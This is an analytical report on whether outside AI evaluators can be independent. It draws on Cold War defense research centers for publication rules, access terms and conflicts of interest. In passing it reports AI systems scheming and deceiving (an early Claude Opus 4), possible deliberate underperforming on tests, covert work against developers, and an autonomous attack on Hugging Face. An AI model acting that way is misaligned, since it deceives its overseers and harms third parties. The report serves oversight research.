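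RAND's practice was also better than deciding separately about each report. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the government had no common policy on the research centers before 1984, and agencies typically decided on outside access to studies case by case. An official who decides that way has usually seen the findings first, and a standing rule makes it harder to release only the favorable ones.

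### The 2026 order to stop publishing

In June 2026 the federal AI testing center, then called CAISI, reportedly received an order to stop publishing its findings about frontier models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on June 9 that the White House was reining in the center as national security concerns grew.

A week before that report, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

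A detailed report on a model that can find flaws in power grid software could help attackers choose a model and know where to look. But the executive order's classified process covers cyber capabilities, while the reported ban covered the center's findings in general. The risk of helping attackers doesn't justify withholding unrelated findings, such as how often a model gives false answers.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded to the reports in a letter to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. He agreed that the government had to protect critical infrastructure and prevent adversaries from stealing American technology, but asked the officials to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible," because other researchers and companies build on it. For example, the center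 had published security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them.

This shows the value of publication, but it also suggests how officials could abuse it. They could publish bad news about Chinese models and classify bad news about American ones. Even if every published report were accurate, a business comparing the models would be misled. Budd's wording would not prevent this, because officials could decide what was "possible" after reading the results.

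On September 3, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* that federal agencies had then been sued amid allegations that the administration could be using its testing framework to hide manipulation and corruption. The advocacy group Protect Democracy criticized the framework, and the agencies had revealed little about how they test models. The allegations are not evidence of corruption, but the agencies will find them hard to rebut while their methods are secret. Publishing the methods would at least let outsiders see which questions the testers had asked, even if some answers stayed classified.

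The center was still not publishing its evaluations when the Associated Press wrote about its staff in November. Some results reach the public through partners, as with Scale AI's chemistry test. This helps, but it gives the partner much of the control over what people learn.

### Developers' approval of evaluators' reports

AI evaluators outside the government often sign confidentiality agreements, and a developer may ask to read a report before publication. The developer can have legitimate reasons, such as correcting an error or protecting a trade secret. The important question is whether it can only comment or can also block publication.

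In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. METR said this was not true of the other reports on its website. The report was largely reassuring, and nothing suggests that OpenAI changed its conclusions. But readers could not know whether OpenAI would have approved an alarming report, so the approval requirement weakened the reassurance.

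Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because of how readily it schemed and deceived. To its credit, Anthropic published that advice in its own report on the model in May 2025, which shows that a developer will sometimes release bad news about itself. The case leaves open whether Apollo could have published the advice if Anthropic had refused.

Transluce protects itself from donors by refusing money that comes with editorial control. A developer can also ask for that control in exchange for access to a model, so an evaluator needs to refuse access on those terms too.

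Selective release can mislead readers even if nobody alters the reports. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find serious problems in four. The developers publish all six favorable reports but only one of the unfavorable ones. Readers see favorable results for six of seven models, or 86 percent, when the true figure is 60 percent. If evaluators announced each test before it started, with its questions and expected publication date, readers would notice the three missing reports.

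### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full, such as a working method for making a pathogen or an unpatched flaw in widely used software. An evaluator that insisted on publishing everything would be reckless, and developers would be right to deny it access.

But "dangerous" can easily become an excuse for hiding something embarrassing. A rule that separates the two could work like this:

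1. Before testing starts, the evaluator and the developer or agency agree on what the test will cover and on a short public statement of results that the evaluator will fill in afterward.
2. The developer or agency gets a fixed time, perhaps three weeks, to ask for cuts. For each one it must say what harm someone could do with that particular detail. Bad publicity, a lower share price and new regulation don't count.
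3. The evaluator makes the same kinds of cuts whether the model did well or badly.
4. The published report shows where each cut is and gives the general reason for it. The evaluator can say whether it agrees.
5. Someone outside both organizations, with a security clearance if necessary, reads the full report and settles disputes.
6. Each cut has an expiry date, which the outside reader can extend if the danger remains.

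Suppose a model breaks into a simulated hospital network by finding a previously unknown flaw. The public report would include the break-in, the number of attempts and their cost, but it would omit the flaw until the software company had repaired it. The same rule would apply to a flaw that another tester knew about but the model failed to find. The hospital's managers would learn that they had a problem without the report giving attackers instructions.

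Publishing the result alone could be dangerous because it could tell criminals which model to use. This is a serious concern for a model that the developer has not released, and the evaluator could reasonably delay the result until the developer releases the model or fixes the problem. The concern is weaker once anyone can use the model, because criminals can try it for themselves, while most hospitals have nobody who could run such a test and would depend on the published result.

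The 1950 bombing study is a harder case because its main conclusion was a military secret. Whatever it cut from the report, the government could not have told the public that the bombing plan was in trouble without also telling the Soviet Union. The rule would have let Truman keep the conclusion from the public but required that someone outside the Pentagon read the full report. Members of the House Armed Services Committee with security clearances would have been an obvious choice, since the committee had recommended waiting for the group's advice before buying new weapons in bulk.

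## Access to confidential information

An evaluator that is free to publish its findings still needs access to information worth publishing. Anyone with an account can test a released AI model without the developer's help. But the developer also has unreleased models, unpublished test results, and records of what its models did inside the company. An evaluator needs permission to see these, and whoever grants it can withdraw it, so an evaluator with more access has more to lose by offending them.

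### Aerospace's right of entry

The Aerospace Corporation needed companies' designs and test results to check rockets and satellites for the Air Force. Rival manufacturers would have wanted this information, but companies could share it with Aerospace because Aerospace had promised never to compete with them.

That promise made cooperation safer, but it didn't oblige anyone to cooperate. A manufacturer that found a crack in a fuel tank might still have preferred to repair it quietly. The Air Force took away that choice by writing into manufacturers' contracts a right of entry that covered their information as well as their facilities. A manufacturer that refused access after a harsh report would have broken its contract with the Air Force, which was paying for the rocket.

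Because this access came from the buyer's power, Aerospace's engineers had little reason to please the manufacturers but more reason to please the Air Force, which could end both the access and the company's main contract. This arrangement worked well for finding cracked tanks, which the Air Force wanted to hear about, but less well for questions about the military's own plans. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Cold War secrecy sometimes kept classified information from research centers that could have used it in their studies.

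The centers also did not share everything they learned. They could combine several companies' confidential information for the government and tell manufacturers what a new system had to do without revealing the secrets behind the requirements. Aerospace could do its job without publishing anything.

An AI evaluator that publishes its findings asks more of the companies it examines than Aerospace did. Like Aerospace, METR doesn't compete with those companies, since it doesn't build frontier models. But a competitor could still learn a developer's secrets by reading METR's report, so a developer will want to limit either what METR sees or what it publishes.

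### What each kind of access can show

An evaluator with access only to the public version of a model can measure how the product responds to its users. Suppose the evaluator asks 1,000 times for help making a pathogen and the model always refuses. The evaluator can report that the safeguards withstood those attempts, but it can't tell whether the model is capable of providing that help, so it can't say much about what would happen if somebody got around the safeguards.

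Testing a model without its safeguards helps an evaluator tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has it but refuses to help. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests. For some recent models, outside groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested versions with and without safeguards. If the version without safeguards gives useful help with a harmful task and the released version refuses, the evaluator knows that public safety depends on the safeguards and can concentrate on trying to break them.

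OpenAI also let several organizations read the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working toward an answer. A low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model lacks the ability or is deliberately underperforming, and the chain of thought sometimes shows which.

Internal records let an evaluator check the company as well as the model. They may include failed tests that the company didn't mention, or logs of a model misbehaving while employees used it. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, warns that documentation describes how a company designed its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they perform under stress.

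Sometimes reading the records is the only practical option. OpenAI ran an experiment to find out how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, by retraining it for harmful purposes. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat it, so OpenAI instead had outsiders review its methods and results over several weeks, and it changed the experiment in response to some of their recommendations.

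Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. An interview is weak evidence by itself, because the employee may be mistaken, loyal to the company, or holding a grudge. Interviews are most useful for revealing problems the evaluator would not have thought to look for.

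Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. The next level requires auditors to see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels aren't feasible yet. So even an evaluator working inside a developer usually can't be sure it has seen the most damaging records.

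### The developer's choice

AI developers have many customers, and none has as much power over them as the Air Force had over missile manufacturers. Bills in Congress would require developers to grant some access, but for now they mostly decide who sees their confidential information. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, they may bring in outside assessors at whatever times and depths are most likely to produce useful results.

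Developers have decent reasons for this discretion. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model might leak it, whether deliberately or by losing a laptop, and the Forum points out that few outside organizations can do this kind of work rigorously and securely. But a developer that chooses the evaluator, the date and the records can also avoid an inconvenient investigation without refusing one outright. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant confidential access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

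OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators in November 2025, which was a useful exception. One contract required an evaluator to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. It treated the outputs of unreleased models, and the evaluator's own work based on them, as confidential. The contract's terms were confidential too, so the evaluator would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it had agreed to.

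### Promises of employee-level access

In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Public alarm about the attack helped produce the much more ambitious idea of letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies with an employee's access. Anthropic promised to do this, and on September 12, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too.

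Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to the developers. The signatories set out five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
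- Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise and lets them share their disagreements with each other and with its employees.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, evidence and terms of access. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
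- The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Protection includes safeguards against lawsuits and funding that they can expect to keep.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

Unlike the control clause in AEF-1, the condition on ownership also covers the developer's competitors. The signatories included the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, whose employers would benefit from better access. They signed in a personal capacity, and the conditions would also bind their employers, so self-interest doesn't discredit the letter. But that interest is a reason to look at what the same organizations accepted two months later.

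OpenAI announced pilots with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for the other two.

| Evaluator | What it will study | Main access |
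|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and saved versions from training, training data, monitoring records, some staff |
| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyzes with its own software |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, and records of its training, tests and monitoring |
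| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company is entitled to screen people who will handle its secrets, but it could use the same power to exclude critics.

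NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on a list of approved contacts approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

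An evaluator looking for deception in one training run can't know in advance which staff conversations matter. Thousands of messages, such as those about product launches, may be irrelevant, but an engineer's complaint that a monitoring system keeps failing might appear on Slack months before it appears in any formal record.

The publication terms are better than those in the 2025 contract in some ways. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

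Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it isn't allowed to publish any results about such models. If the internal model is the most worrying one, the public won't learn that from Transluce's report. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access to that committee. Like the Air Force, which received Aerospace's findings, the committee has some authority over the company being evaluated. But the committee belongs to the foundation's own board, whereas the Air Force was a customer.

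Goodfire's assignment is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but readers should judge its published findings as those of a consultant to OpenAI.

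Mowshowitz also argued that people should welcome the pilots, because OpenAI held them voluntarily, but still recognize that they fall short of Altman's promise. Both points are right. OpenAI could have avoided much of the criticism by promising in September only what it delivered in November.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had recently finished a similar project at Anthropic. It wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the company's research, because AI that helps build better AI could make progress hard to control. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

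METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed benchmark results (some from unreleased models), staff surveys, and figures on staffing and computing power. But Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated the index was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

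METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

Outsiders can't check most of this. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

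Anthropic's reason is credible, since competitors would want a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might read such evidence differently, so readers lose more when it is hidden than when the details of a clear result are hidden.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could still state that, except where noted, no further redactions were important to its conclusions. The contrast may come from the subject, because the pace of research is more of a commercial secret than many safety problems are. It may also be that evaluators can show less of their evidence the closer they get to a company's core work.

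Even so, METR's access produced something the public could not have found alone. In August, Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

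In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information from this review too, and it let METR publish the disagreement.

### The fear of losing access

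Critics argue that evaluators will soften their reports because they want developers to invite them back. Bak-Coleman considers this a gap that AEF-1 can't close. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, cite earlier research on scholars who depend on industry's infrastructure and face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize it. The argument needs several premises:

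1. The evaluator needs confidential access for work it cares about.
2. The developer can refuse the next request without giving a reason.
3. The evaluator expects an unfavorable report to make a refusal more likely.
4. Its staff have enough discretion over questions and wording for this expectation to change the report.
5. Nothing pushes equally hard in the other direction.

Evaluators need access to confidential information, since METR could not have compared the two versions of Anthropic's risk report without it. While evaluations are voluntary, however, developers can refuse new requests. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter asked for protection from retaliation, but the specific protections they named concern lawsuits and funding, and would not cover a developer's decision not to renew an invitation.

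It is less clear that unfavorable reports make a refusal more likely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the same risks and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access. A developer may want a demanding evaluator because approval from a lenient one is worth little. But this example involves only one evaluator and one developer, and METR's reputation may protect it in a way a new organization could not count on.

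Cases in which a developer refused an evaluator access because of a critical report would be hard to document even if they were common. The developer can blame security or a lack of staff time, and an evaluator that still hopes for access has reason not to complain in public. An evaluator that fears losing access may also never write a critical report.

One episode at OpenAI is close to being an example, but isn't one. In October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, while the researchers said that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

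If OpenAI's account is right, the firings were ordinary discipline. Either way, they did not cut off an evaluator because of something it had published. But employees who saw colleagues fired in a dispute over outside contacts may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, which can reduce its access even if its contract stays the same.

Evaluators have enough discretion for fear to affect their reports. METR could truthfully have opened its assessment of Anthropic with the estimate of 1.4 instead of a doubling. It chose the more alarming figure, which is some evidence against timidity, although it also disclosed that one of its evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic. Fear would probably affect the questions evaluators propose more than the reports they write. An evaluator might not ask for the Slack messages because asking would annoy its host, and no reader would notice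 the omission.

Evaluators also face pressure to be tough on developers. Many have staff and donors who worry about AI, and an evaluator loses most of its value to both readers and developers if readers suspect it of flattery. These pressures probably outweigh the fear of losing access when a finding is dramatic, but they are weaker when the evaluator is only choosing between two adjectives to describe a finding.

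Transluce will soon face this problem. It and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing about OpenAI's tests while it negotiates for better access to them. Agreeing on the terms of the 2027 assessment before Transluce drafts its report on the pilot would remove much of that pressure. Transluce has also promised to publish which access requests OpenAI approved and declined. If it does the same for the 2027 assessment, readers will at least be able to see whether OpenAI declined more requests after a critical report.

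## Personal conflicts of interest

An evaluator's staff and trustees have savings, spouses and career plans that could bias their judgment. GAO's *Federal Research* (2019), a review of the Defense Department's study centers, defines a personal conflict of interest as a situation in which someone who can materially influence findings or recommendations may lack objectivity because of financial interests, personal activities or relationships. An engineer who owns shares in a missile company has no conflict while working on payroll software, but would have one if asked to compare that company's missile with a rival's.

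A personal conflict of interest exists even if the engineer would have been fair. It can bias someone for or against a company, since a person who left after a quarrel may judge the company too harshly. Rules about organizations don't cover these personal ties. Aerospace's promise never to build rockets, for example, did not remove the conflict of an engineer who had kept shares in TRW.

### Four remedies

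Disclosure means telling an employer, a sponsor or the public about a tie. It takes little effort and lets the person keep working. But the person still has the interest, and readers rarely know how far to discount a report because of it.

Divestment means giving up the interest, usually by selling it. A RAND employee who inherited stock in the middle of a project sold it, which removed the potential conflict. Selling shares removes a financial motive almost completely, but divestment can't remove a conflict that comes from a marriage or from opinions formed during ten years at a company.

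Recusal means that a person with a conflict stays out of the work it affects. RAND, for example, took an employee off a project because the employee's spouse did commercial work in the same area. When someone is recused, the remaining staff lose that person's knowledge. Recusal also works less well near the top of an organization, because a president who steps aside from a study may still decide the pay and promotions of the people who finish it.

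A waiting period bars people from evaluating a company for some time after leaving it, or from joining it for some time after evaluating it. Old loyalties may fade, and evaluators will find it harder to trade a favorable report for a job. However, the length of the wait is always somewhat arbitrary, and a person who keeps shares in a former employer has as much reason to favor it after the wait as before.

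### Trustees who sat on two boards

The Bell Report, a 1962 White House review of government contracting, noted that people from universities and companies doing federal research often sat on the boards of research centers. According to GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), the review acknowledged that the public benefited from having knowledgeable people in charge, but warned that these overlapping boards could also harm the public. It said trustees should follow the spirit of the new rules for government consultants, which required consultants to disclose their private interests and not advise on matters affecting those interests.

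The subject then got little attention for two decades, until Congress returned to it in the defense appropriations act for fiscal 1992. The act barred funding for any center with a trustee who also sat on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the Defense Department had approved the center's conflict policy for trustees. The department left approval to each center's sponsor and declined to set common criteria.

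The 141 people who served as trustees in fiscal 1993 had ties to 447 private firms, and 51 of those ties were to firms among the department's 100 largest contractors.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Contracting Practices for the Use and Operations of DoD-Sponsored Federally Funded Research* (1994) found 28 instances of a person sitting on the boards of both a center and a major defense contractor. Every center's operator had an approved policy, every trustee had disclosed their affiliations, and trustees had recused themselves at least six times. But the contracting officers for nine of the ten centers didn't know the affiliations. An officer who received a study favorable to a contractor would not have known to ask whether a trustee of the center was also a director of that company.

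### Uneven rules for staff

The same audit found that the centers' disclosure rules for employees differed widely.

| Center | Employees who had to file disclosures |
|---|---|
| RAND's three centers, Center for Naval Analyses, Logistics Management Institute | Senior research and administrative managers, every year |
| Aerospace | Employees, every two years or when their circumstances changed |
| MITRE | Those advising the government on choosing a contractor, about outside jobs only |
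| Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), Lincoln Laboratory, Software Engineering Institute | None |

Risk doesn't easily explain these differences. IDA analyzed weapons tests for the Pentagon, and its analysts could have had as much reason as Aerospace's engineers to favor a manufacturer. Federal employees who worked on purchasing or handled companies' confidential data had to file financial disclosures every year.

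Contracting officers thought conflicts were unlikely because nonprofits and universities ran the centers. That was reasonable for the organizations, but their employees could still have personal conflicts, such as owning shares in Lockheed. One center dismissed four employees in 1991 and 1992 for violations that included misusing confidential company information. The offices that ordered 108 of the 229 audited projects told the Inspector General that they had not reviewed the work for conflicts.

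GAO found in 1996 that safeguards still varied by sponsor. MITRE's agreement contained a general promise to avoid conflicts. The Center for Naval Analyses required every employee to submit a yearly conflict statement and could dismiss those who failed to report a conflict.

Staff on loan to the government caused a different problem. From January 1990 to June 1993, an IDA employee worked at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, managing its program at the Software Engineering Institute, another federal research center. The employee could recommend new projects there and cancel existing ones. IDA continued to pay the employee's salary, and the Pentagon reimbursed IDA.

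The employee had promised in writing to take no official action that might affect IDA. The promise was sensible but may have been impossible to keep fully, because when Congress capped spending on the defense centers as a group, canceling a project at one could leave more money for another. The Inspector General recommended that the Pentagon stop using staff from any of the centers to oversee them.

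### Dennis Blair and the F-22

In 2006 the Air Force wanted to buy 60 F-22 fighters under a three-year contract instead of one year at a time. The law required it to show that this would save a substantial amount, and the Pentagon asked IDA to do the analysis. IDA's president, the retired admiral Dennis Blair, also sat on the boards of EDO, which made the F-22's missile launchers, and Tyco, which made small electronic parts for the plane. *The "I" Doesn't Stand for "Independent"*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, put his EDO holdings at 31,787 shares and stock options.

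The *Washington Post* reported the connection on July 25, the day of a Senate hearing on the contract, and three senators asked for an investigation. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006) draws on interviews with Blair and ten other witnesses, including six analysts who had worked on IDA's F-22 studies.

By then IDA had a written policy requiring employees to disqualify themselves from any work related to a company in which they had a significant interest, including a seat on its board. Regular employees generally could not hold such seats. Blair testified that before he became president in 2003, he and the trustees' search committee had agreed that he would stay out of studies involving an EDO matter. In practice, Blair decided which studies involved one.

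In 2004, Congress ordered an independent estimate of the F-22's cost, and Blair joined the senior group reviewing IDA's work on it. He reasoned that the estimate was only one part of deciding how many planes the Air Force would buy, and that it would not examine EDO separately. He also thought a president should watch over the quality of an important study, and he considered how little of EDO's revenue came from the launchers. He did not consult anyone at IDA about joining.

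These reasons had some merit, since EDO's share of the program was less than half of 1 percent of the cost. But a person with a conflict can nearly always find reasons like these, so someone else should have considered them. Blair understood the rule but misjudged where it applied. He did recuse himself in December 2005 from a study of equipment for jamming roadside bombs, because EDO and a Tyco subsidiary both made it.

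The Inspector General concluded that Blair broke IDA's rules by not disqualifying himself from all its F-22 work. His place on the group reviewing the cost estimate was an actual conflict. His role in the later study of savings was too small to be one, since he did little more than sign the order, receive progress reports every two weeks and read the result. He should still have stepped aside from that study, because IDA's president can influence any of its studies.

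The Inspector General also concluded that the breach had no effect on either study. The analysts testified that Blair gave them no guidance, and his remarks at the cost estimate's opening meeting were described as "booster-ish." The analysts also said that nobody had changed the savings report and its figures matched their working papers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stepping Down Anyway*, IDA researcher Richard Nelson pointed out that the study had found the Air Force's own savings estimate too high. An analyst trying to help EDO would have had little reason to lower that estimate.

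The finding is strong evidence that Blair didn't interfere directly, but weaker evidence against subtler influence, since the witnesses were defending their own work and may not have noticed that they wanted to please their president. Still, EDO's stake was small, and the Pentagon had formally decided on the three-year purchase a month before it asked IDA for the analysis.

Establishing whether Blair broke the rules takes different evidence from establishing whether he changed the results. Anyone who knew his directorships and IDA's policy could have identified the breach in 2004, before the first study began. Finding out whether the breach affected the results took a federal investigation after both studies were complete. If a breach counted only when it changed the result, nobody could enforce the rule in time to protect a decision. The Air Force had already relied entirely on IDA's analysis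 to show Congress that the contract would save enough money, and Congress needed some reason to trust the analysis when it arrived.

The breach also does not prove that IDA's figures were bad. The senators had good reason to question the study, but they could not tell from the conflict whether its savings estimate was too high or too low.

Blair listed his EDO and Tyco directorships on his disclosure form every year from 2003 to 2006. IDA's general counsel then summarized the trustees' forms for the board chairman and for Blair, who was IDA's president. The Inspector General found that IDA's oversight was too weak for anyone to notice that Blair should have stepped aside.

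Blair left EDO's board on July 31, gave his shares to charity and gave up his options. He resigned as IDA's president in September, which POGO's *No More Conflicts for Admiral Blair* called no surprise after months of criticism. A simpler solution had been available in 2003, when Blair became president and left an advisory committee at Raytheon because the company's business overlapped too much with IDA's. If he had also left EDO and Tyco then and sold any shares, he could have supervised every F-22 study.

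### Instruction 5000.77

The Defense Department now has common rules for its centers in Instruction 5000.77, which took effect on January 31, 2018. It replaced a 2011 plan that had also required conflict policies. A revision in November 2019 only updated office symbols and references. As GAO described the instruction that December, the organization that runs a center has to:

- Cover everyone who can materially influence findings, including chief executives, trustees, consultants and subcontractors' employees.
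- Screen people for conflicts every year or at the start of each task.
- Require them to disclose financial and other interests that might affect their objectivity, with a $15,000 threshold for financial ones.
- Protect confidential information.
- Train staff about conflicts when they join and every year afterward.
- Report a conflict to the contracting officer and the main sponsor as soon as it identifies one.

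All five of the department's study centers had policies that included key parts of the instruction. At the start of each project, IDA uses software to check whether staff or members of their households have ties to companies in the field. IDA may waive a holding in a single company if the holding is worth less than $15,000. RAND also screens staff for each task, because they don't know in advance which projects they will work on during the year. At the Center for Naval Analyses, employees who skip the required ethics training can't fill in their time cards, so they aren't paid until they finish the training.

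GAO relied on written policies and interviews with the centers' representatives, so its findings are better evidence of what the rules are than of how many conflicts they miss. But the rules would make Blair's mistake harder to repeat. A check at the start of the F-22 estimate should have turned up his tie to EDO, and a report to the sponsor would have let officials who did not work for him consider whether it was a conflict.

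### AEF-1's disclosure questions

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, also follows the standard.

Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Section 2.4 requires them to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." A checklist breaks this duty into specific questions, including whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors. The standard also covers direct equity held by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependent.

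Bak-Coleman published a list of gaps in these questions on December 3. An evaluator can truthfully answer no to the question about simultaneous employment even if they left the developer last month, finished consulting for it last week or have a job offer from it. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about the recent past too. The journal *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

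Two of Bak-Coleman's examples concern past work. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credits him on its *Frontier Risk Report*, an assessment that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his previous job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later coauthored a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. These examples show that the checklist can be complete and correct but still omit something a reader would want to know, though neither is evidence of a biased finding.

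The third example is the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic during the assessment published on November 5, 2026. To its credit, METR disclosed the talks, though it correctly answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. METR's own test, which depends on a reasonable outsider's trust, is broader than the checklist's and would cover a job candidate evaluating a prospective employer.

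Readers still can't do much with the disclosure. In Blair's case, they could at least ask whether the result had helped EDO, but here it isn't obvious which result would have helped Anthropic. METR's estimate of a doubled pace alarmed people worried about AI, but it may have appealed to investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Taking the candidate off the assessment when the talks began would have helped more than telling readers afterward.

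Bak-Coleman also objects to the standard's narrow treatment of family and friends. In an invented example, a man who founded an AI company with his sister gives her his shares, leaves the company, and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of these ties.

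Even if the general duty in section 2.4 covers all of them, it relies on people to recognize their own conflicts. IDA's handbook also told staff to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, but Blair decided that his own interest was too small to matter. A specific question gives people less room for that reasoning. In its September open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks evaluators to "disclose and mitigate" conflicts, which is better than disclosure alone, but evaluators still need a rule for when to step aside.

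Transluce's conflict-of-interest policy bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. Interests held through a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependent count. Staff, board members and contractors who carry out or oversee an evaluation must also report potential conflicts.

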